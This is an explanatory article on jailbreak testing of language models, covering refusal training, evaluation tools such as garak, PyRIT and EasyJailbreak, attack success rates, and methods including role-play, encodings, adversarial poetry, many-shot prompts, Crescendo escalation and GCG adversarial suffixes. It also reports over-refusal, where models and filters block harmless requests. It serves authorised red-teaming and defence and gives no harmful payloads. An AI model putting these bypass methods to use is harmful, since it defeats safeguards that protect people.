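# Tools and maintained libraries for jailbreak testing of language models

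## What is a jailbreak test, and what software does it take?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People usually target chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually ask for help with something dangerous or illegal. Jailbreak testing means trying such inputs, with permission, to learn which ones work. It is part of red-teaming, the authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures before others do. A tester can type attempts into a chat window, but a thorough test takes thousands of attempts and requires software to store the requests, apply the attacks, call the model, score the answers and keep records.

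### How a chat model comes to refuse

In its first stage of training, on text from the internet, a language model learns to continue text and little else. Developers train it to refuse requests afterwards. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical pipeline in which the developer trains the model further on ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that human raters prefer. If the examples and ratings favour declining a dangerous request, the model learns to decline it.

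Developers also use adversarial training, in which they build jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, points out that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, while attackers keep finding new ones. Better training can still make a large difference. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

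Whoever deploys the model can add a second layer of protection with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the software places before the user's input. These instructions may include rules about what to decline. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. This protection is limited because the model receives the instructions and user input as one stream of text, so a user can write text that competes with the instructions.

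Filters are a third layer. They are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. One design from Anthropic saves money by working in two stages. A probe that needs very little computing power checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier. Together, the two stages add about 1% to computing costs.

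Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The drawback is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

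This makes "the model" an ambiguous target for a tester. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is testing only its training, unless they add a system prompt or filters. Testing a commercial chat service involves every layer at once, and the tester may not be able to tell which layer stopped an attack.

### What does not count as a jailbreak

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The victim is usually the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's restrictions.

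The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people were saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under Willison's definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions in outside material, but it also has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own instructions compete with the system prompt, and this category overlaps with jailbreaking. It therefore helps to check what "injection" covers in a tool's documentation.

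A person who controls a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. A jailbreak, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and works only through the input. The distinction matters when comparing tools because retraining a model requires quite different software from sending it prompts. Usage varies here too. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list malicious retraining among jailbreak techniques, although their experiments use only prompts.

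### One test from start to finish

Hong and colleagues treat every result as depending on five choices: a dataset of requests, an attack, a target model, a defence and a judge. Changing any one of them changes what the test measures.

Suppose the first item in the dataset is [PROHIBITED REQUEST], a placeholder for something the developer wants the model to decline. The dataset can be a plain file with an identifier for each request. A short script first sends the request unaltered. If the model answers, the item is not much use for testing jailbreaks, because there was no refusal to get past.

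If the target refuses, the tester applies an attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a single attack as a transformation, a function that takes the base request P and returns a new prompt P′. For example, P′ might be [FICTIONAL FRAME + PROHIBITED REQUEST] or [PROHIBITED REQUEST + SUFFIX]. Fixed transformations like these take a few lines of text-handling code. Other attacks search for a P′ that works, and some of them use an attacker model, a second language model that writes or refines the attempts. Those need a loop, a limit on the number of tries and a way to feed the target's replies back in.

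The code also depends on the tester's access to the target. With black-box access, which is normal for models that a company hosts, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means having the weights and the gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. Testers get that with open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they then need a machine-learning library and usually a powerful graphics processor. Some hosted services fall in between and return, for instance, the probability of each word. Of the 20 attacks in Hong and colleagues' test platform, 16 work with black-box access and four require white-box access.

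Next the script sends P′ to the target model, the model under test. It reaches a hosted model through the company's programming interface and runs a downloaded one with local software. The tester has to set the system prompt, the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Any defence also runs during this step. An input filter may stop P′ before the model receives it, and an output filter may replace the model's answer with a standard refusal.

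The model's reply is [RESPONSE], and a judge marks it 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The crudest judge is a rule that looks for the stock opening phrases of a refusal. A tester can also use a trained classifier, a general language model with written marking instructions, or a person. In practice, testers rarely use people. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the evaluation tools included AI judges and none explicitly supported human scoring.

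Someone still has to decide what the judge should count as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5 giving what the hacker described as useful information on subjects such as explosives and chemistry. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards. People can disagree about how to mark the same output, and a test with a written criterion at least makes that disagreement visible.

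The last component is a log detailed enough for others to check the result later. The platform from Hong and colleagues records the prompts, responses, judge's decisions, settings, number of queries, running time and timestamps. Timestamps matter because a company can change a hosted model at any time. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to re-examine published comparisons of attacks, but the logged data were not detailed enough, so they had to run new experiments.

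A jailbreak test can be too large to run by hand. Hong and colleagues ran 100 requests through 1,662 compatible combinations of model, attack and defence, and had three automated judges score the 166,200 responses.

### Attack success rate

The standard summary of all those ones and zeros is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test requests for which the judge records a success, under a stated number of attempts. With n requests, and y equal to 1 for a request that succeeds and 0 for one that fails,

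ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) ÷ n

For example, a test might use ten requests. Without an attack, the judge counts the model's answer to one of them as harmful, so the baseline is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. With the attack and one attempt at each request, the judge counts four answers as harmful. The ASR is 40%, so the attack added 30 percentage points to the baseline.

Then the tester makes five attempts at each request, counting the first, and scores a request as a success if any of the five works. Seven requests now succeed and the ASR is 70%, although the attack has not changed. If 13 of the 50 attempts succeeded, the share of attempts that worked is only 26%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because an attack success rate normally counts the goals an attacker reached, not the attacks that succeeded. An ASR reported without the number of attempts is close to meaningless,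 and a fair baseline for the 70% would also give the unaltered requests five attempts each.

### The software, and the question of upkeep

The first jailbreaks required no special software. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users wrote prompts by hand and shared them online. One of the best known, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), asked the model to play a character without restrictions. In 2023, GCG automated the search for jailbreaks. It uses a model's gradients to find an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model more likely to comply when the tester adds it to a request. PAIR, which followed, uses an attacker model that revises its prompts based on the target's replies. Researchers were soon testing their attacks on different requests and scoring them with different judges, and in 2024 two benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, provided standard requests and judges. Wu,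 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, credit these benchmarks with reducing duplicated work and giving researchers a common way to test new attacks.

The tools that testers use today fall roughly into four kinds, which differ in how much of the test they supply.

| Kind of tool | What it supplies | What the tester adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation harness | Software to run, log and score tests | Requests, attacks and often some code | Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute |
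| Scanner | A stock of attack prompts, with detectors to judge the answers | A target | garak, from NVIDIA |
| Attack library | A collection of attack methods behind one programming interface | A target and requests | EasyJailbreak, from academic researchers |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of requests and a fixed way of scoring | A target and usually an attack | HarmBench |

The trade-off is mostly between convenience and control. CSET puts Inspect at the control end, since it can run almost any test a team can program, and garak at the convenience end, since it is ready to run but has built-in assumptions about attackers. (CSET calls garak "benchmark-style" and describes its focus as prompt injection, which is another example of the vocabulary problem.) EasyJailbreak splits an attack into interchangeable modules, such as one that transforms the prompt and another that evaluates the result, so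 that researchers can recombine them.

The boundaries between these kinds of software are loose. *AJAR* (2026) groups EasyJailbreak with PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit that can also use one AI system to attack another. A tester may well combine several kinds, running requests from a benchmark through attacks from a library and using a harness to keep the log.

CSET's survey lists 23 resources, which suggests that jailbreak tools are not as scarce as people often complain, even though some of the resources do other jobs. The survey also raises a more serious problem, the age of the tools. A fixed set of prompts won't include new attacks unless an active developer adds them, and CSET reports that many existing tools have no such developer. According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), adding an attack from a new paper to an existing framework requires engineers to understand the method, adapt it to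 the framework's interface and check that it reproduces the published results.

Who maintains these tools matters more here than how many exist. Maintenance means regular releases, fixes and compatibility updates from identifiable people. Another question is whether tools for attacking models get as much maintenance as tools for evaluating them. Maintenance could easily differ between a company-backed scanner and code that a research group posted with a paper.

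## How do fictional framings, disguised requests and long conversations get past a refusal?

The oldest jailbreaks are ordinary text. A tester puts the request inside a story, encodes it, splits it into parts, places it after a long run of examples or works up to it over a conversation. All of these need only black-box access, and several need no programming. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why such text gets past a refusal, and much later research builds on them.

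### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims can conflict, which Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives". In prefix injection, for instance, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a particular compliant phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless. Refusals rarely come after such a phrase in its training text, so once the model has written the phrase, it is more likely to answer the harmful request.

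"Mismatched generalisation" arises because safety training uses a much narrower range of text than the first stage of training. The model may therefore have learned abilities, such as reading encoded messages, that the safety examples never cover. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model can understand and answer it but has had no practice at refusing it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now outdated. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which had already informed the models' safety training, and labelled the answers by hand.

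| Method | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Splitting up sensitive phrases | 34% | 59% |
| Best role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several methods | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

Variations on these methods support both explanations. When the researchers replaced the compliant phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4's rate fell from 22% to 6%. Another method, which forbade the usual language of refusals, worked on 25% of requests, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules. So the content of the instructions mattered, as the competing objectives explanation predicts. Results with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, support mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests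 in Base64, while GPT-4 could and answered about a third of them, so the more capable model had a weakness that the other lacked. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not inspect the models' training data or weights.

### Fiction, role-play and respectable reasons

A fictional framing presents the request as part of a creative task. The model continues the story and includes the harmful material because the plot needs it. Hong and colleagues class this as misleading the model about the user's purpose. In role-play, the tester describes a character who would answer the request and asks the model to reply as that character. Answering then lets the model both follow instructions and keep a consistent voice. The tester needs a chat window and some writing skill.

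Developers can train models to resist role-play prompts, as Claude v1.3 shows. It resisted every one that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-play, which is over-refusal. Other jailbreak methods still worked on it.

Academic framing leaves the request recognisable but gives a respectable reason for it, such as teaching or research. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats this as a case of competing objectives, since the stated purpose strengthens the model's tendency to help. Historical and past-tense versions are phrased as questions about how people once did something. The information requested may be the same, but the prompt now resembles a history question, so safety training that ties refusal to direct requests for instructions could easily miss it. These framings are hard to block without also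 blocking real students and historians, who write in the same way.

These techniques can still work on fairly recent models. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes an attacker model that held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first message. Two of those three used an academic framing, and the other presented the request as network stress-testing. Fifteen conversations are far too few to rank the models, and the attacker model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini.

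### Ciphers, rare languages, code and verse

Encoding a request changes how it looks without changing its meaning. The tester converts the request with a cipher or a standard encoding, which takes a few lines of code, and the model has to decode it before answering. Keyword filters miss the encoded request because the keywords no longer appear in it, and the model may fail to refuse because its safety training contained little encoded text. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simpler filter may be unable to decode a request and so fail to flag it.

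Translating a request into a low-resource language, one with relatively little training text, works in a similar way. A model may be able to answer requests in such a language even though its safety training hardly covers that language. The tester needs a human or automatic translator for both the request and the answer.

A harmful request can be split into pieces that look harmless separately. The prompt contains these pieces and instructions for combining them, so the full request appears only after the model puts them together. Choosing where to split the request takes some judgement, and Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 do this by picking out the sensitive words.

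Code and structured documents combine several of these effects. The tester puts the request inside a program as a value, or inside a form as a field, and asks the model to complete the program or fill in the form. That task is reasonable in itself, and refusals are unusual in this setting. The tester needs to know enough programming to build a wrapper that the model will process correctly.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives a more formal account of why changing a prompt's form matters. It divides a prompt X into C, the intent that makes it harmful or harmless, and S, surface features such as format and sensitive words. In safety training data, S often correlates with C. Because S is simpler, the model tends to learn to refuse based on S, although only C should determine whether it refuses. That would explain why a disguised harmful request can get through and why a harmless question containing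 the word "exploit" may be refused.

The best recent test of how a request's form affects refusals is an experiment with poetry. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) began with 20 handwritten poems, each ending in a harmful instruction. Across 25 models, the poems succeeded 62% of the time. The researchers then used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 requests from a standard benchmark into verse, and sent each model both versions once. DeepSeek-R1 and two other models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

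The prose requests succeeded 8% of the time and the verse versions 43%. I trust the second experiment more than the first because it compares the same requests in two forms.

 The judges' standard was broad, since willing engagement with a harmful request could count as unsafe even without detailed instructions.

Success rates also varied widely between developers. Verse succeeded 72% of the time on DeepSeek's models and 66% on Google's, but only 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it did slightly worse than prose. Developers can therefore largely train or filter away a weakness to verse. The results fit mismatched generalisation, but Bisconti and colleagues did not separate metre from metaphor or storytelling, so they cannot say which feature caused the effect. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), adds a fictional frame and a structured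 task to the change of style, and treats the resulting attack as a composite of known weaknesses.

In tests by Hong and colleagues, the success rates of encodings and split requests also varied by model. CodeChameleon, which hides the request with an encoding, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 68% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. DRA, which splits the request and conceals its purpose, succeeded on 91% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 but 36% of those to Gemini 3 Flash. Most fixed transformations had success rates near zero on GPT-5.2, where the average across 16 attacks was 4.7%. Some attacks scored low on weaker models because the models failed to decode the request, not because they were safer.

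### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking uses the model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The tester writes a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request at the end. The model still refuses after a handful of examples, but with enough of them it continues the pattern and answers the request.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), now also history, describes tests with up to 256 examples. Long prompts of this kind had only recently become possible: at the start of 2023 a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a year later some could take in a million. The effect followed a power law, which has the form

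L(n) ≈ K × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, K and α are positive constants, and L is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, which falls as that answer becomes more probable. If α were 0.5, going from 64 examples to 256 would halve L. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests the attack uses ordinary learning from context. Larger models often needed fewer examples, perhaps because they learn better from context.

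Further training to refuse these prompts only raised the number of examples needed. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, but that result is weak evidence about a hosted service that screens its prompts. The tester needs a model with a long context window and a supply of example answers, but hardly any skill.

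### Gradual escalation

In a multi-turn attack, the tester starts with an innocent question on a related subject and moves towards the real request in small steps. Crescendo, the best-known version, builds each message on the model's previous reply. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, tested it by hand on public chat systems, with at most four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the last message and sent it again. They report one failure across ten tasks on each of six systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Claude 3, although an output filter caught two of the successes.

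*PsychoPass* (2026) attributes the method's success partly to filters that score each message alone, since no single message need look harmful. But the model has the whole conversation, so something must also go wrong in the model. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this failure inside two versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from benign answers by the model's internal activity, then applied it to the final answers from five successful Crescendo conversations. The more of the earlier conversation they included, the smaller the share of the answer that the classifier marked as harmful, even though the answer's wording did not change.

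One of the two models had a defence called circuit breakers, which disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful output. Earlier work had found that it cut the success rate of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, though the researchers found that the automated scoring did not always match their own standard. This again looks like mismatched generalisation, with a defence that did not adequately cover conversations.

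Gradual escalation may not fully explain why long conversations succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that success rises with the number of turns, and that prompts which seem benign alone can work in a conversation. But in *PsychJail* (2026), which trained an attacker model to persuade four targets, the median success came on turn one and the mean between turns 1.20 and 1.37. The training rewarded early success, which partly explains this result. In *ADVERSA*, only one of the four jailbreaks needed a second turn, when the attacker reframed a request that GPT-5.2 had firmly refused. A ten-turn conversation also gives the attacker up to ten tries. To test whether escalation helped, a tester should record the turn on which the attack succeeded and compare the conversation with the same number of separate attempts.

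### The first few words of the reply

A later theory looks at where in the reply safety training takes effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models that developers had made them from. At each position k in a harmful answer, they measured

D(k) = KL(aligned model ‖ base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

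Two further tests are consistent with this. Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but when the researchers started its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also started the chat models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

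This makes the competing-objectives explanation more specific. If refusal depends on the opening words of the response, an instruction that controls those words removes most of the protection. Mismatched generalisation is still needed as an explanation, because this account doesn't explain why a model fails to begin with a refusal when it receives an encoded request or a poem.

Training may concentrate on the first tokens of a refusal because, as Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, a base model already knows how to continue a refusal once it has begun. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at that position is smaller than G√(2ε), where G is a constant. A confident model therefore learns little from the later tokens. The proof assumes a very small ε, but they regard measured probabilities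 of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the bound is G, which rules out very little, so the theorem illustrates this tendency more than it proves it.

The same paper argues that depth is only part of the problem. Inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could make the model switch to answering, even after a long safe opening. This requires control over the model's partly written reply, so it is not an ordinary chat attack. But it suggests that the underlying weakness is a tendency to continue whatever has just begun, which many-shot prompts and Crescendo plausibly exploit too.

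Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign in four open-weight models that this helps them notice disguised requests. Using a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would refuse, with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) similarly found that disabling the parts of a model most important for reasoning barely affected its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

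However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and reads the model's internal state there. It reports that signs of harm become clearer the further into the answer this is done, so the model may have information that does not affect its behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against extending findings about particular models to safety training in general. Developers can also spread the effect of training beyond the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) spreads it across an explicit assessment that the model is trained to write before it responds.

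### What a program can store

These mechanisms decide how much of an attack fits in a library.

| Technique | What a program can store | What it needs during the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiction, role-play, academic framing | A text with a slot for the request | Only the target |
| Encoding, code or document wrapper | A conversion function | A target that can decode the result |
| Verse, past tense, translation, splitting | Instructions for rewriting | A person or model to rewrite each request |
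| Many-shot | A bank of example exchanges | A target with a long context window |
| Gradual escalation | A procedure for choosing the next message | An attacker, a judge and the conversation so far |

Templates take the least space to store, but they also become outdated fastest. Russinovich and colleagues note that input filters can block a known jailbreak effectively because its text is often recognisable. Rewriting each request gives a filter less to match, but it requires a call to another model. The poetry experiment needed only one fixed set of instructions and five sample poems to convert all 1,200 requests into poems.

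Escalation cannot work as a fixed list of messages, because each message depends on the model's last reply. *MT-JailBench* (2026) divides such attacks into a strategy, a way of writing prompts, a way of refining them, a judge, and rules for when to continue or retry. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted whole Crescendo conversations into a single prompt, the attack generally still worked, but someone had to supply the model's side of the dialogue, and each transcript covered only one request.

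The settings matter even when a library supplies the procedure. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran Crescendo through PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, and allowed ten turns and ten retries after refusals. *PsychoPass* also ran it through PyRIT but allowed eight turns and two retries, so the two Crescendo results came from quite different tests.

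## How do programs find adversarial suffixes and other jailbreaks automatically?

A person can try only a limited number of stories, ciphers and conversations by hand, so automatic attacks use a program to search for prompts that work. The program proposes a prompt, measures how close it came to working, and uses the result to choose the next one. With white-box access, the program can calculate how probable a compliant answer is even while the model still refuses. With black-box access, it usually gets only the model's reply, which a separate grader has to score.

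### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known white-box method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the request as it is and searches for an adversarial suffix to put after it. Its aim is to make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening that agrees to the request and restates it. If that opening consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is

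L = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_H)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the opening. The lower the loss, the likelier the opening.

In a harmless example, the target opening is "Good morning" and each word counts as one token. With the current suffix, the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.1 and, once "Good" is in place, "morning" a probability of 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −(log 0.1 + log 0.5), or about 3.00. If swapping one suffix token raises the first probability to 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged, the loss falls to about 1.61. The probability of the whole opening has risen from 5% to 20%, so the program keeps the swap and looks for another.

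Zou and colleagues aimed for an opening of this kind because targeting a complete answer would tie the search to one request and one of many possible wordings. Targeting only the first token isn't enough, because a suffix could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject. A short opening works because safety training mostly affects how a reply begins, as Qi and colleagues later measured.

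Finding good swaps is hard because a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single swaps at every step. The gradient estimates the effect of all of them at once, but only roughly, because gradients describe tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. It picks 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest. In the original experiments it did this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 evaluations.

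To make one suffix work on many requests, the program adds up their losses. It starts with one request and includes the next once the suffix works on all the current ones. A suffix built this way from 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers only one position at each step, succeeded on 35% with the same number of evaluations.

### Why some suffixes work on other models

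An attacker can't get gradients from a closed model, but Zou and colleagues found that they often didn't need them. They built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested those suffixes on commercial models with 388 requests.

| Target (2023) | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
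| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures are now history, and people mostly quoted the last column, which gives the attacker up to four tries at each request.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were so vulnerable to the transferred suffixes because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. More generally, models trained on similar text may pick up similar weaknesses. Suffixes can also become too specialised to the open models used in the search. In one run, the success rate on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models was still falling slowly.

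*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looked inside the models for predictors of transfer. It used the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. Requests that closely matched this pattern were harder to jailbreak with a transferred suffix, and the best predictor of transfer was how strongly the suffix pushed the model's internal state away from this pattern. This fits the idea of a shared weakness, though some transfers succeeded too rarely for the statistics to be very informative.

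Whether a suffix counts as general depends on the threshold used. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) described GCG suffixes as inherently universal and transferable, even when built on one model for one request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and found that most worked on other requests too, but the threshold was success on only 2% of the requests tested. Transfer to newer closed models was already weak in 2023, when *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues) tested suffixes made on Vicuna. They succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, but 4% on a later version of GPT-4, 4% on Gemini Pro and 0% on two Claude models. That test used different requests and a different judge from those behind the GPT-4 figure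 in the table, so the drop between the two GPT-4 figures is only a rough guide.

### Gibberish, and the filters that catch it

GCG suffixes usually read as a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code, because the program accepts any token that makes the target opening more likely and the loss doesn't reward readability. Occasionally a fragment resembles an instruction. Zou and colleagues found one that was roughly an instruction to restate the request in agreement, which is what they had been optimising for.

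The jumble makes these suffixes easy to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising a prompt is:

perplexity = exp(−[log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] ÷ N)

where x₁ to x_N are the prompt's tokens. Ordinary sentences score low and random tokens score high, so the filter blocks anything above a threshold. Chao and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among their 100 unaltered requests. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%, while that of their own method, PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, fell only from 88% to 81%. They also tried SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and compares the answers. It cut GCG to 5% and PAIR to 39%.

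Neither result measures how well the defences would withstand an adaptive attack, because Chao and colleagues found their prompts on undefended models and only then switched the defences on. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for readable text from the start. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports that simply requiring the search to produce coherent text often spoils the attack. Its method avoids this by using a second language model, a diffusion model, to guide the search towards plausible text. The method needs no gradients from the target, and perplexity filters caught its prompts less often than those of rival methods. A perplexity threshold set on short English requests might also block legitimate code or unusual languages, but Chao and colleagues did not measure this.

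The effect of later safety training is less clear. Chao and colleagues credit it for the resistance of Llama 2, on which GCG had a 2% success rate in their tests. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% on the same model, but with different requests and a more lenient standard of success. They also noticed what looked like an input filter on Claude's website, so training may not fully explain Claude's resistance there. They had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working, so a published suffix may fail today because a developer blocked that particular string.

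### Suffix attacks in 2025 and 2026

GCG still breaks small open models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on three of them in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. For requests to write harmful code, the GPT-OSS figure was 12.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist better, but the three models come from different developers, so the quality of safety training could also explain the difference. They also ran a small search, with 100 candidates a step for 200 steps, which is less than a tenth of the evaluations in the original GCG experiments. The 4.0% is therefore closer to a lower bound on GCG's success rate than to an estimate of what it can achieve.

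A suffix can also make a model comply but change the subject. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a universal suffix made two Qwen2.5 models (14B and 32B) answer willingly, but on subjects such as comic-book characters and fitness. Their answers averaged below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. The longer target opening was supposed to prevent this change of subject.

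The most informative recent evidence on transfer comes from prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether AI agents carried out hidden instructions. They built universal attacks with GCG on Qwen3-4B, selected cases where these had worked at least once, and tried them on other models. The success rate was 47.5% on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was under 2%, even though the selection favoured the attack. Getting an agent to send an email is a different task from getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, so these rates don't apply directly to jailbreaks. But as in the jailbreak results, suffixes transferred fairly well within a model family and poorly outside it. All of the models tested are older than the ones companies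 now sell.

Researchers still modify GCG. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tries putting the optimised tokens before the request, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reduces computation by predicting the gradient from the model's internal state. Tan and colleagues sometimes let their program accept a slightly worse token swap so that it doesn't get stuck, but this made little difference when GPT-4o judged the results. GCG is still a reasonable stress test for an open-weight model before its release, but it now looks like a poor way to attack someone else's closed model.

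### Search without gradients

The gradient may matter less than GCG's name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same, success on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, against about 25% with the gradient. This result comes from two of their four test settings, so it shows only that the gradient was not worth computing, not that random swaps are better. The program still needs the model's probabilities to calculate the loss and choose which swap to keep. Some hosted services return enough of these probabilities to make random search possible without the weights.

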